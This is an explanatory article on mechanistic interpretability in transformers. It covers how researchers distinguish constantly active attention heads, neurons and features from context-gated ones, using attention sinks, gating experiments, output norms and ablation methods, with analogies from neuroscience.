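# Telling apart constantly active components from context-triggered gating in transformers

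## What it means for a component to be always on or switched on

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current large language models. It predicts the next piece of a text by passing vectors of numbers through many small parts, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what each part contributes. Many parts contribute only on some inputs. This can happen in two ways that look alike from the outside.

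Deleting an attention head, a part that carries information from earlier words to later ones, can make a model worse at predicting computer code without affecting its predictions of ordinary prose. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes a head like this in Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta. Such a head may be inactive on prose until something in code switches it on. Or it may send out much the same signal on both, with later layers using that signal only on code. Deleting the head gives the same result in either case. But the code detector is in or before the head in the first case and after it in the second, so the two explanations lead to different predictions for text that nobody has tried yet, such as a spreadsheet formula.

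### The parts involved

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that, because everything enters the stream by addition, the final scores for the possible next tokens (the logits) are a sum of direct contributions, one from each component. A component here is any part of the model whose output we can isolate and replace.

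An attention head does two jobs with separate sets of weights. The first is matching. The head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at that token and each earlier one, takes the dot product of the query with every key, and turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one, using a function called softmax. The second job is writing. The head takes the residual vectors $x_j$ at the tokens it attends to, transforms them with its value-output matrix $W_{OV}$, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at the current token $i$:

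$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) follows both jobs in a model that has to map a word group to its opposite. Information about "large" and "opposite" at the fifth position produced keys that matched the query at the eighth. The value-output weights then turned the representation of "large" into that of "small".

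A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it always has to attend to something. A head with nothing to contribute usually puts its weight on an attention sink, often the first token, whose value vector is tiny. The head then attends heavily but outputs almost nothing, which is one reason to distrust attention maps as a record of what a head does. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews several studies in which heads with high attention weights turned out to matter little.

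The other main parts are the neurons of the MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, which work on one token at a time). Each neuron compares the residual stream with one input pattern, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed output vector scaled by the function's value. Its output can therefore change in size or flip sign, but otherwise keeps the same direction. Neurons and heads often mix several meanings, so researchers also train a second network to represent activations with units called learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used these features to describe what all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small write. Heads in the early layers write mostly single words, word pairs and other syntax, and those in the middle layers write more abstract concepts.

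Two interventions are common. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, its average, or a value from another input to see what changes. An activation swap, also called activation patching, inserts a component's output from one input into a run on another.

### Tonic, phasic, dormant, gated

Neurophysiologists named this kind of contrast long before transformers existed. The review *Synaptic Properties and Plasticity Mechanisms of Invertebrate Tonic and Phasic Neurons* traces the terms to work on vertebrates, in which "tonic" described neurons with sustained firing and "phasic" described neurons that fire in bursts and adapt quickly. The standard example of a constant signal with a function is the output of the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions. Their output neurons constantly inhibit their targets. Humphries (2025), in *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal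 Ganglia Output*, gives typical rates of 30 spikes a second in rodents and around 60 in primates. On the usual account, a pause in this firing lifts the inhibition, a process called disinhibition, and lets the target neurons respond to their other inputs.

Some evidence conflicts with the usual gating account. Humphries points out that the output neurons also speed up in many tasks, and that these speed-ups are timed to the action as tightly as the slowdowns are. A simple on/off gate would not need them. *Neural activity during a simple reaching task in macaques* also reports recordings that conflict with gating. Tonic firing can also change in rate. In *Tonic firing mode of midbrain dopamine neurons continuously tracks reward values*, 19 dopamine neurons slowly raised their sustained firing as the value of a reward increased.

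Interpretability papers mostly use terms other than "always on" and "switched on". Guo and colleagues call a head active at a token if it contributes significantly to the residual stream there, and dormant if it contributes minimally. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) uses "inactive" and compares several definitions of it, some based on attention weights and others on value vectors or the head's output. Other papers use "gate" and "default", or "constant vector" for a change made by fine-tuning.

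In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) apply the neuroscience concept of gating to attention. They trained a transformer with two layers and four heads on a memory task from neuroscience, in which each symbol comes with an instruction to store it in one of two registers or to ignore it. In the second layer, entries marked "store" drew 86.8% of the attention and entries marked "ignore" drew 0.4%. When the researchers inserted key vectors from a version of the text where a "store" had become an "ignore", attention moved away from that entry in every test. The keys thus worked as an input gate, while the queries worked as an output gate by determining which register the head read. So even within one head, the switch may be at an earlier token than the one where the output appears.

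The labels above partly describe a component's output and partly its effect, and solving the puzzle requires distinguishing the two. A component is tonically active if its output stays roughly the same across contexts, whether or not its effect does. It is gated if its output stays near a resting level until some condition, called the trigger condition, is met, and then changes markedly.

### Output times gain

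Let $m$ be the readout, the number that scores the behaviour of interest, for example the difference between the logits of two candidate answers. In context $x$ the component has output $o(x)$. The downstream gain $g(x)$ is how much $m$ changes per unit of that output in the same context. Then, roughly,

$$\text{effect}(x) \approx o(x)\cdot g(x)$$

The formula takes the dot product of the output and gain vectors, so only the part of the output along the gain direction counts. It is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) define a component's effect as the change in the readout when its output on one prompt is replaced by its output on another. They estimate this effect as the difference between the two outputs times the gradient of the readout. If the replacement is zero, the estimate is the product above with its sign reversed.

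Each factor can stay constant across contexts or vary, which gives four cases.

| Output | Gain | Effect across contexts | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | constant | the same everywhere | tonically active, works like a bias |
| constant | varies | depends on context | tonically active, used selectively |
| varies | constant | depends on context | gated |
| varies | varies | depends on how the two line up | mixed |

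*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a case close to the first row, in which a few huge values in the residual stream hardly change with the input and act as fixed biases that the model depends on.

A toy model by Guo and colleagues is an example of the third row. They trained a one-layer transformer on strings of characters that follow ordinary letter-pair statistics, except that after a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character is a copy of the character before the trigger. The attention head attended to the preceding character on those three triggers and to the start token, which has a very small value vector, on all other characters. Without the head, the model did worse than a random guess on the copied characters and exactly as well as before on the rest.

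The second row, a constant output with a varying gain, has a worked-out counterpart in neuroscience. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, played rats a train of sound pulses that differed in side and in pitch, with a cue for which of the two to go by. In their model the push that one pulse gives to the decision is the dot product of an input vector (how the pulse moves the neural activity) and a selection vector (how the circuit converts such a movement into a lasting change of mind). That is output times gain under other names. They also show that the difference between two contexts splits exactly. In the notation used here,

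$$\Delta(o\cdot g) = \bar g\cdot\Delta o + \bar o\cdot\Delta g$$

where a bar marks the average of the two contexts and $\Delta$ the difference between them. The first term is the share due to a change in output, the second the share due to a change in gain.

Suppose the head contributes 2 logits on code, the product of an output of 4 and a gain of 0.5. If the output on prose is still 4 but the gain is 0, the change in gain accounts for the whole difference. If the output is 0 and the gain is unchanged, the change in output accounts for all of it. If the output is 2 and the gain is 0.25, the head contributes 0.5 logits on prose, and the two changes each account for 0.75 of the 1.5-logit difference.

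The terms are hard to tell apart in real recordings, and Pagan and colleagues argue that the existing data fit any mix of them. Signals about the irrelevant feature appeared in frontal cortex, in rats as in earlier work on monkeys, but this is only weak evidence against a change in the input. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, trained recurrent networks with connections so simple that only the input, and not the selection vector, could change between contexts. The irrelevant signal was still present, because it had changed along the direction that the network reads but survived in other directions. They also built a network by hand in which only the selection vector changes, a pure case of varying gain, and conventional analysis gave similar pictures for both. For a transformer, this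 means that the overall size of a head's output is a poor guide, because what matters is the part that later layers read.

Good performance does not settle the matter either. Pagan's rats all did the task well, and they used different mixes.

The table doesn't show which state is normal for a component. A gated component stays near its idle level until its trigger turns it up. A default-on component is active unless a condition suppresses it, and the output of the basal ganglia is usually thought to work this way. Both belong in the third row if the gain stays constant, but a default-on component will look tonically active if the sampled inputs never include the suppressing condition. According to *Cognitive-motor interactions of the basal ganglia in development*, lifting the basal ganglia's inhibition allows a movement but doesn't directly cause it. The target still needs some other input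 to drive it.

A component with a constant output may also matter by changing how strongly another component acts. According to *Absolute measurement of fast and slow neuronal signals with fluorescence lifetime photometry*, the effect of a dopamine burst depends on how many receptors the tonic level already occupies. Similarly, a transformer head with a steady output could set how much effect another head's output has.

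### Where the product fails

The product treats the gain as a fixed slope, but in a real network the slope changes with the output. In softmax attention, for example, Kramár and colleagues note that if only one key changes, the attention weight on it is a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) of the match score, nearly flat at both ends. If the weight starts at 0.01 and the score rises by 4.6, the starting slope would give a weight of about 0.06, but the actual weight is about 0.5. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the general rule that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once the score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$.

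Saturation causes the same error. Where a nonlinear function is flat, the measured gain is near zero, even though a large enough change in the output would move the readout a lot.

Normalisation is a less obvious source of context dependence. Each layer rescales the residual stream before reading it, and Ferrando and colleagues point out that this step is linear only if one treats the scale as a constant. The scale depends on everything in the stream, so a component's gain can fall just because other components have written large vectors. A component with a large output also lowers its own gain.

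Kramár and colleagues found another failure, cancellation. A component may raise the readout directly and lower it through later layers. Its total gain is then near zero even though two strong paths use its output, so it would be wrong to conclude that nothing downstream uses it.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares the first-order estimate with the effect of actually replacing a component's output, across 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by actual replacement but 27th by the estimate. The main cause was curvature in the network after the component. If $\delta$ is the change in output, the leading error is $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where the matrix $H$ describes how the gain changes with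 the output. Computing this term takes one more backward pass. Correcting for it usually improved the estimate, but on one task the change in output was so large that the correction made the estimate worse and had to be applied in several smaller steps. The product of gain and output change is useful for identifying which factor changed between two contexts, but measuring how much that change mattered requires replacing the output.

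### Matters of degree

Few components are strictly on or off. Attention weight follows an S-curve as the attention score rises. It changes gradually in the middle of the curve and behaves something like a threshold when the score starts far down the flat end. The test inputs partly determine which behavior a researcher sees. If every example falls well above or well below the steep part of the curve, a graded head will look like a switch.

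Heads also perform more than one operation, so one head could well be always on for one operation and gated for another. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by the operation it served, excluding attention to sinks. Almost every head mixed operations, and the median head's most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention.

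Whether a component counts as always on also depends on whether its output is compared across the tokens of one prompt, across different prompts, or across whole domains such as code and prose. A component can be constant across one of these and vary across another. In Guo's toy task, the triggers were the three most frequent characters, so the head switches on and off many times in a line. Its average over a long passage should hardly differ from one passage to the next, so anyone who records only that average would classify the head as constant.

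It is just as easy to mistake a context-triggered component for an idle one by testing it only on generic text. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) examined induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. These heads attended to the first token on generic text but became active on prompts that repeated a random sequence. Heads with higher induction scores tended to change more (a correlation of 0.43 in GPT-2, 0.44 in Pythia and a weaker 0.18 in Llama). Heads that attend to the previous token were already active on generic text and showed no such shift.

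The readout matters as much as the inputs. The toy model's head has no effect when the model is scored on letter pairs, but it is essential when the model is scored on copied characters. Any description of a component as always on or gated must therefore specify both the inputs and the readout. The toy head, for example, could be described as "gated from token to token, on strings from this generator, scored by the loss on copied characters". If a head matters on code and is idle on prose, comparing GitHub and Wikipedia text supports little more than "gated between GitHub and Wikipedia text, scored by next-token loss". The comparison doesn't show whether the trigger is programming, indentation or a particular bracket.

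## Measuring when a component is active

The code head in Llama 2-7B is gated only if its output on prose falls close to a resting level, which is usually near zero for an attention head. An attention map alone isn't enough to establish this, because the size of the output also depends on the vectors that the head reads.

### How a head can write almost nothing

Suppose a head gives the weight $a$ to a sink token. Let $u_s$ be what the head would write if it attended only to the sink, and $\bar u$ what it would write if it left the sink out and kept the other tokens in the same proportions. Then

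$$\text{output} = a\,u_s + (1-a)\,\bar u$$

When $u_s$ is close to zero, what remains is the ordinary output multiplied by $1-a$, a factor that Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, treat as an implicit gate. They show that it follows an S-curve:

$$1-a = \sigma\Big(\log\sum_{j\neq s} e^{z_j} - z_s\Big)$$

Here $z_j$ is the attention score of token $j$ before softmax, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The gate is half open when the combined score of the other tokens equals the sink's score, and about 5% open when the combined score is 3 lower.

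*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports how close $u_s$ is to zero in GPT-2 Medium. In the median head, the vector for the first token was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. If such a head puts 95% of its attention on the first token, that token adds about 5% of a normal output (0.95 divided by 19.4), and all the other tokens together add at most about another 5%. The head's total output is small, but the sink may supply half of it. In half of the heads the ratio is smaller, so their sinks are further from zero.

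### Active and dormant heads

Gurnee's team suggested in January 2024 that attention to the first token works as an off switch for heads. That October, Guo and colleagues worked out how training could produce one. They trained a model on a toy task called Bigram-Backcopy, in which the model must respond to any of three trigger characters by copying the character before it. The model learned both the bigram and backcopy parts of the task within about 1,000 training steps, but the start token's attention score kept rising and its value vector kept shrinking long after that.

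They propose that the two changes reinforce each other. On characters where the model doesn't need the head, anything the head copies from earlier text makes the prediction worse, so training raises the start token's score. Once that token takes most of the attention, its own value vector is the main thing the head adds, so training shrinks that vector. Attending to the start token then does less harm, which lets its score rise further. For a simplified model, Guo and colleagues proved that if the start token's value vector is the same small constant in every direction, its score grows like $\tfrac12 \log t$ over training time $t$. The pressure to raise the score weakens as the start token takes more of the attention, but it never quite disappears.

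If the explanation is right, sinks should not form when a head's attention weights can all be zero. The researchers tested this by replacing softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero. The model still learned the task, and neither the sink nor the shrinking value vector appeared. They also examined training checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model. In layer 24, attention to the sink tokens rose to between 90% and 100%, while the value vectors of those tokens became much smaller than those of other tokens.

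Guo and colleagues used head 25 in layer 16 of Llama as their example from a large, fully trained model. They plotted its attention on three random samples of GitHub text and three of Wikipedia text. The head attended to the sink on Wikipedia and to other tokens on GitHub. Deleting it hurt predictions only on GitHub, which fits this pattern. They chose this head from many that behaved differently in different contexts because the context that triggered it was easy to interpret, so it is probably a cleaner case than most.

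Deleting the head does not, on its own, rule out the possibility that it writes steadily but matters only on code. The attention sink on Wikipedia makes this unlikely, but neither an attention map nor a change in loss measures what the head writes.

### Scoring heads by attention or by output

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 12 scores for inactivity on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. The most important comparison is between the attention that a head gives to the first token and the size of its output. For a text of $N$ tokens, with $a_{i,1}$ as the attention from token $i$ to the first token and $o_i$ as the head's output at token $i$, these are

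$$\text{first-token weight} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{i,1} \qquad\qquad \text{average output norm} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert o_i\rVert$$

A head counts as inactive if its attention weight on the first token is above a threshold, or if its output norm is below a separate threshold. The other scores use the spread of the attention weights, the length of the value vectors, or the output at the last token. Each score also has a version divided by the layer's average, because typical norms differ a lot between layers. For the output norm, a threshold of 0.1 on this version picks out heads whose norm is less than a tenth of the layer's average.

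The researchers then tested whether the models stayed accurate without the heads that each score identified. They set the outputs of those heads to zero while a model answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They repeated this with different thresholds to find the largest share of heads they could zero out while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

On average, 4.6% of heads could be removed using first-token weight, compared with 12.2% using the best of the other scores. The gap was widest for the OLMo models. In the version trained to follow instructions, the figures were 1.5% using first-token weight and 19.5% using output norm. Average output norm relative to the layer was the best score for 8 of the 14 models, and first-token weight was the best for 3. On a test of physical common sense, 10.0% of heads could be removed using first-token weight and 21.4%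 using the best alternative. On a test of pronoun resolution, the figures were 6.9% and 14.5%.

First-token weight can fail because not every model uses the first token as its sink. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second, and the OLMo models split the attention between two tokens. A head can also spread its attention over several tokens that all have tiny value vectors. With each score set to pick about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, first-token weight picked fewer than one in five of the heads picked by each unrelated score.

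The 12.2% figure uses whichever alternative score worked best for each model, chosen after the fact, so a single score fixed in advance would do somewhat worse. Output norm also has a built-in advantage, because removing a vector close to zero can't change much unless later layers amplify it. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is a coarse measure of a head's effect, because a head can shift the probabilities without changing which answer is most likely.

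The researchers chose which heads to remove separately for each forward pass, so a head removed on one question could stay in place on the next. The result therefore doesn't mean that 12% of heads are useless. One would expect this result if many heads are gated, but the percentage alone doesn't show how often the same heads were idle.

### Sinks that carry a signal

A head with low output is idle, but a head with a strong attention sink may still be active. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sink that look the same on an attention map. A do-nothing sink has a value vector near zero, so attending to it suppresses the head's output. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, so every token that attends to it receives the same vector.

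They prove a bound that links attention, output and value. If a head gives at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention to the sink and its output is no longer than $\delta$, then the sink's value vector satisfies

$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. With 95% of the attention on the sink, an output of at most 0.05 and a longest value vector of 1, the sink's value can't be longer than about 0.11. So a head with a strong sink is idle only if the sink's value is small, and that is easy to check.

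A broadcast sink is also visible in the head's outputs across tokens. If every token receives roughly the same vector, scaled by its own attention weight, the matrix of outputs has a rank close to one. Fesser and colleagues measure this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals one when all the outputs are multiples of a single vector.

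They trained small models on two tasks to see whether these signs appear where they should. In one task, a head had to output zero for tokens on one side of a dividing plane and copy the rest. It learned a sink whose value vector was close to zero. In the other task, a two-layer model had to add a rotated copy of one chosen token to all the others. The sink that formed had a value vector as long as those of ordinary tokens, and the stable rank of the layer's output was about one.

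Both kinds also occur in trained models, but the study's pretrained models were all vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches. In DINOv2-G, one group of sinks, mostly in the early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the ordinary length. Another group, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and outputs of rank close to one.

Interventions confirmed the difference between do-nothing and broadcast sinks. Zeroing the value of a do-nothing sink barely changed the model's final representation of the image, while giving the sink an ordinary value disrupted that representation. Zeroing the value of a broadcast sink changed the representation substantially. Replacing it with the sink value from another image did much less damage than inserting an ordinary value, so the vector these sinks send out appears to depend little on the image.

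A head that writes nearly the same vector on every image is close to tonically active, but it would look dormant on an attention map.

It is unclear how common this is in language models. Attention in a vision transformer runs in both directions, so a patch can gather information from the whole image before other patches attend to it. In a GPT-style model, the first token can attend only to itself, so if it is always the same start marker, its value vector is the same for every prompt. A first-token sink with an ordinary value could then only add a fixed vector, scaled by the attention weight. A sink later in the text is less limited because it can take in information from earlier tokens. Guo and colleagues found that full stops also act as sinks in OLMo, for example.

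### What happens when models get a real gate

If sinks exist to switch heads off, a model that can switch heads off directly shouldn't need sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by multiplying each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's hidden state. They trained a 15-billion-parameter model with and without these gates. The gates reduced the average share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The average gate value was 0.116, so the gates were mostly closed.

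The attention sink mostly disappears when the gate can both respond to the input and close. Two variants show that both properties matter. When the gate was learned but the same for every input, the first token still received 36.4% of the attention. When the gate depended on the input but could never fall below 0.5, the first token received 45.1%, almost as much as with no gate.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) ran a wider comparison in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, training a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch for each variant. They report the sink ratio, roughly the share of heads whose attention to a sink exceeds a set level.

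| Gate on the attention output | Sink ratio |
|---|---|
| none | 46.0% |
| depends on the hidden state, separate for each channel | 4.5% |
| depends on the hidden state, separate for each head | 6.4% |
| depends on the hidden state, one for all heads | 31.2% |
| constant, separate for each channel | 42.2% |
| constant, separate for each head | 41.3% |
| depends only on the token's position | 41.1% |
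| depends only on which token it is | 31.1% |

This is some of the best evidence that many sink heads are gated. If most of them were always idle, a constant gate could close them permanently and the sinks would not be needed. In the Bigram-Backcopy task, the current character alone determines whether the head is needed, so a gate that depends only on the token would be enough. In the 7-billion-parameter model, such a gate removed only about a third of the sinks (last row of the table), so for many heads the condition probably involves the context as well as the current token.

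Sinks may do more than switch heads off. Sun and colleagues observed that heads with sinks mostly attend to nearby tokens, and suspected that the sink helps a head ignore distant text. When they trained a model only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of earlier text, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0% with no change in overall performance. The ratio also depends on training settings, and ranged from 18.6% to 51.5% across five learning rates. The number of sinks in a model therefore doesn't measure how many of its heads are idle.

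Gates also affect the two kinds of sink differently. When Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with gates like Qiu's, do-nothing sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, while broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. A gate can suppress a head's output in place of a do-nothing sink, but it can't send a shared vector to every token, as a broadcast sink does.

Some current models have such mechanisms built in. According to Fu and colleagues, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 use explicit gates. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V4 instead add a learned number to the denominator of the softmax, which absorbs attention without contributing any output. In either case, a head can be off while its attention to the first token is low, so a measure based on first-token weight would wrongly classify it as active. For a gated model, one has to measure the head's output after the gate. If the gate has a separate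 value for each channel, part of a head can be off while the rest is on.

### When a neuron is on

The simplest measure for neurons is firing frequency, the share of tokens on which a neuron's value is above zero. Gurnee and colleagues recorded it over 100 million tokens. They also looked for neurons that had a close counterpart in other versions of the same model, trained from different random starting points.

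In GPT-2 Medium, only about 1.3% of neurons had a gap between "off" and "on" in their input to the nonlinear function. Their input was usually below zero and occasionally far above it, as expected of a detector for something rare. In the remaining neurons, the input typically followed a bell curve, which has no such gap, so for most neurons the firing frequency depends on the chosen threshold.

The neurons that fired most often each responded to a pattern and wrote a vector pointing in nearly the opposite direction, so they partly removed from the residual stream whatever they detected. Most were in the first quarter of the network. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't explain this result. It does show that a neuron can fire often and still have an output that varies a lot, since the amount it removes depends on how much of the pattern is there.

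Some neurons act as switches for heads. To find them, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how far each neuron's output vector would raise a head's attention to the first token, using

$$h = w_{\text{out}}^{\top} W_Q^{\top} k_{\text{first}}$$

where $w_{\text{out}}$ is the neuron's output vector scaled to length one, $W_Q$ is the head's query matrix and $k_{\text{first}}$ is the key of the first token. A high positive score means that the neuron pushes the head towards its sink. They tested one high-scoring neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 Medium by deleting its contribution to the input of a single head in layer 5. The head then attended less to the first token and wrote a longer output. So when this neuron is active, the head is less active. Measuring the head would show that its output changes with context, but at least part of the condition comes from a neuron in the layer before.

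Sun and colleagues describe the gated type of neuron that most newer models use. It compares the residual stream $x$ with two input patterns instead of one and multiplies the results:

$$\text{value} = \text{SiLU}(g)\cdot u, \qquad g = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x, \quad u = w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$$

The function SiLU$(g) = g\,\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive, and never falls below about −0.28. Since $g$ and $u$ can each be positive or negative, a gated neuron has four states.

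| Gate input $g$ | Other input $u$ | Value of the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive, can be large |
| positive | negative | negative, can be large |
| negative | positive | negative, usually small |
| negative | negative | positive, usually small |

Counting values above zero works badly here because it leaves out the second row, where the neuron can be strongly active, and includes the fourth, where the gate is nearly closed. The first two rows also have opposite effects, so a neuron that promotes an answer in one context can suppress it in another with an output of the same size. The average over both contexts might then be close to zero.

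Even the sign of $g$ does not reliably indicate whether the component is active. With $g=-1.3$ and $u=10$, the value is about −2.8, which is larger in magnitude than the 1.8 from $g=2$ and $u=1$. Recording both inputs and the magnitude of the product is safer.

Sun and colleagues also traced the source of the huge, almost constant values in the residual stream that act as biases. In Llama 2-7B, these values come mainly from an early MLP layer, where the two input patterns of certain neurons are nearly collinear. The output of these neurons grows roughly with the square of how well a token matches the patterns, so it is negligible for most tokens and enormous for a few. In the seven models the researchers tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced the huge values at the start of the text but rarely did so later. The values therefore look constant when the first position is compared across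 prompts, but sharply gated when tokens are compared within one prompt.

### Features that are on much of the time

Each learned feature is either at zero or on, which was expected to make activity easy to measure. But some features fire on a large share of all tokens, and researchers suspected that these dense features were a side effect of training the feature network. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

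Researchers removed the dense features' directions from the model's activations, then trained a new feature network on what was left. The new network learned far fewer dense features. Removing the same number of ordinary features had no such effect, so the dense features reflect something in the activations themselves.

Many of these features came in pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions, including most of those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. These features can't take negative values, so it takes two to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Such a pair can make a constant component look gated. Suppose a direction in the residual stream always carries some value, positive on half of the tokens and negative on the other half. The feature list would show two features that are each active on half of the tokens, although nothing in the model switches on or off.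 Subtracting one feature's activation from the other's, or projecting the residual stream onto the direction, recovers the continuous signal.

Sun and colleagues then asked what the dense features do. Some correlate with a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or text, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information. Others promote or suppress tokens that begin with a certain letter. One such feature fired on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R.

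The causal evidence is stronger for two other groups. One consists of pairs in the middle layers that seem to track the current topic. In one text, one side of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features separated healthcare from a press conference. Adding one of the two directions while the model wrote a continuation often shifted the continuation towards the matching topic. Another language model judged the continuations by comparing them with examples. For the best pairs, it found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A label based on one document would therefore be wrong for another.

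The other group lies in directions that have almost no direct effect on the choice of the next token. Removing some of these directions changed how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible tokens. Holding the final normalisation constant made this change much smaller, so these features appear to work by altering the scale of the residual stream. Removing other features in the group had a negligible effect. High activity in a dense feature is therefore a good reason to test it, but removing it may have little effect.

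### Choices that change the result

Most of the measures above reduce a vector to its length, which can mislead. Suppose a head writes a vector of length 4 on both code and prose, but in different directions. Its output changes with the context even though its norm is constant, so it is not tonically active. Showing that an output stays the same requires comparing the vectors themselves, for example by checking how much of each one the average vector accounts for.

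Where one measures a head also matters. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took the norm before the head's output matrix, which can shrink some directions and stretch others. They repeated the test in three models with the norm taken after the matrix. The average share of removable heads was similar (8.6% before the matrix, 8.3% after), but it fell in two models and rose in the third. The choice could matter more for a single head.

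A projection onto one direction is more specific than a norm. If the direction is the gradient of the readout, the projection measures the part of the output that affects that readout, for small changes. But it misses effects produced in other ways. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium with one of the largest weight norms in the model and almost no direct effect on the logits. It would count as inactive by its projection onto the logits, but when they fixed it at higher values, the final normalisation scaled everything down and the model's predictions became less certain. Activity and influence are separate measurements, because a norm leaves out the downstream gain and a projection includes it only for the chosen readout.

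Thresholds cause problems even with a good score. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set their thresholds so that 15% of the heads in an OLMo model counted as inactive. The threshold for first-token weight was 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on the common-sense test, while the threshold for relative output norm was far more stable, at 0.457 and 0.435. But a head that writes 45% as much as its neighbours is not really inactive. A plot of all the values is more informative than a count of those above or below a threshold, because it shows whether the values form two clusters or one broad spread.

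Averaging gate values over tokens hides switching, as it would in Guo's toy task. Fu and colleagues rate the importance of a head by its average gate value over all tokens in a batch, and find that a fixed minority of heads dominates in each model. But a head whose gate stays constant at 0.2 gets the same rating as one whose gate switches between fully open on a fifth of the tokens and closed on the rest. Telling them apart requires the gate value at each token, or at least the spread around the average.

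The choice of text can change even which layers the inactive heads seem to be in. Measured by first-token weight, over 60% of the heads in layer 23 of the OLMo model were inactive on MMLU. On the common-sense test, the inactive heads were concentrated in early layers, with over 50% in layer 3. Measuring by output norm gave similar results on both tests.

Length alone can have this kind of effect. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fed the model longer pieces of the same documents, fewer heads counted as inactive by first-token weight. The formula for the implicit gate suggests one reason. If a text has 100 times as many tokens with the same scores, their combined score rises by $\log 100$, or about 4.6, and a gate that was 5% open becomes 84% open. Models can learn scores that compensate for this, but they may not. A comparison between code and prose should therefore use passages of equal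 length and measure the head at the same positions in both.

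## Ablation and the constant part of a component's output

Zeroing the output of the code head in Llama 2-7B doesn't show whether the head is gated or constantly active. Some other replacement values keep the constant part of the output, which makes it possible to tell the two cases apart.

### What each replacement removes

Suppose a component's natural output on input $x$ is $o(x)$, and a researcher replaces it with $a$. If the downstream gain is $g(x)$, the readout changes by roughly

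$$\Delta(x) \approx g(x)\cdot\big(a - o(x)\big)$$

The common methods differ only in the choice of $a$.

| Method | Replacement $a$ | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | the whole output, including the constant part |
| Mean ablation | $\bar o = \mathbb{E}[o(x')]$, the average over a sample | the deviation from the average |
| Resample ablation | $o(x')$, the output on a random other input | the deviation, with another input's deviation put in its place |
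| Optimal ablation | $a^*$, the constant that does the least damage | whatever no constant can supply |

Splitting the output into its average and its deviation from the average shows how the first two are related:

$$\Delta_{\text{zero}} \approx -g(x)\cdot\bar o - g(x)\cdot\big(o(x)-\bar o\big) \qquad\quad \Delta_{\text{mean}} \approx -g(x)\cdot\big(o(x)-\bar o\big)$$

The extra term in zero ablation, $g(x)\cdot\bar o$, is what the constant part of the output contributes in that context.

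Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last method in the table. If $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction and $M(x;a)$ its prediction with the output held at $a$, the optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big)\big]$$

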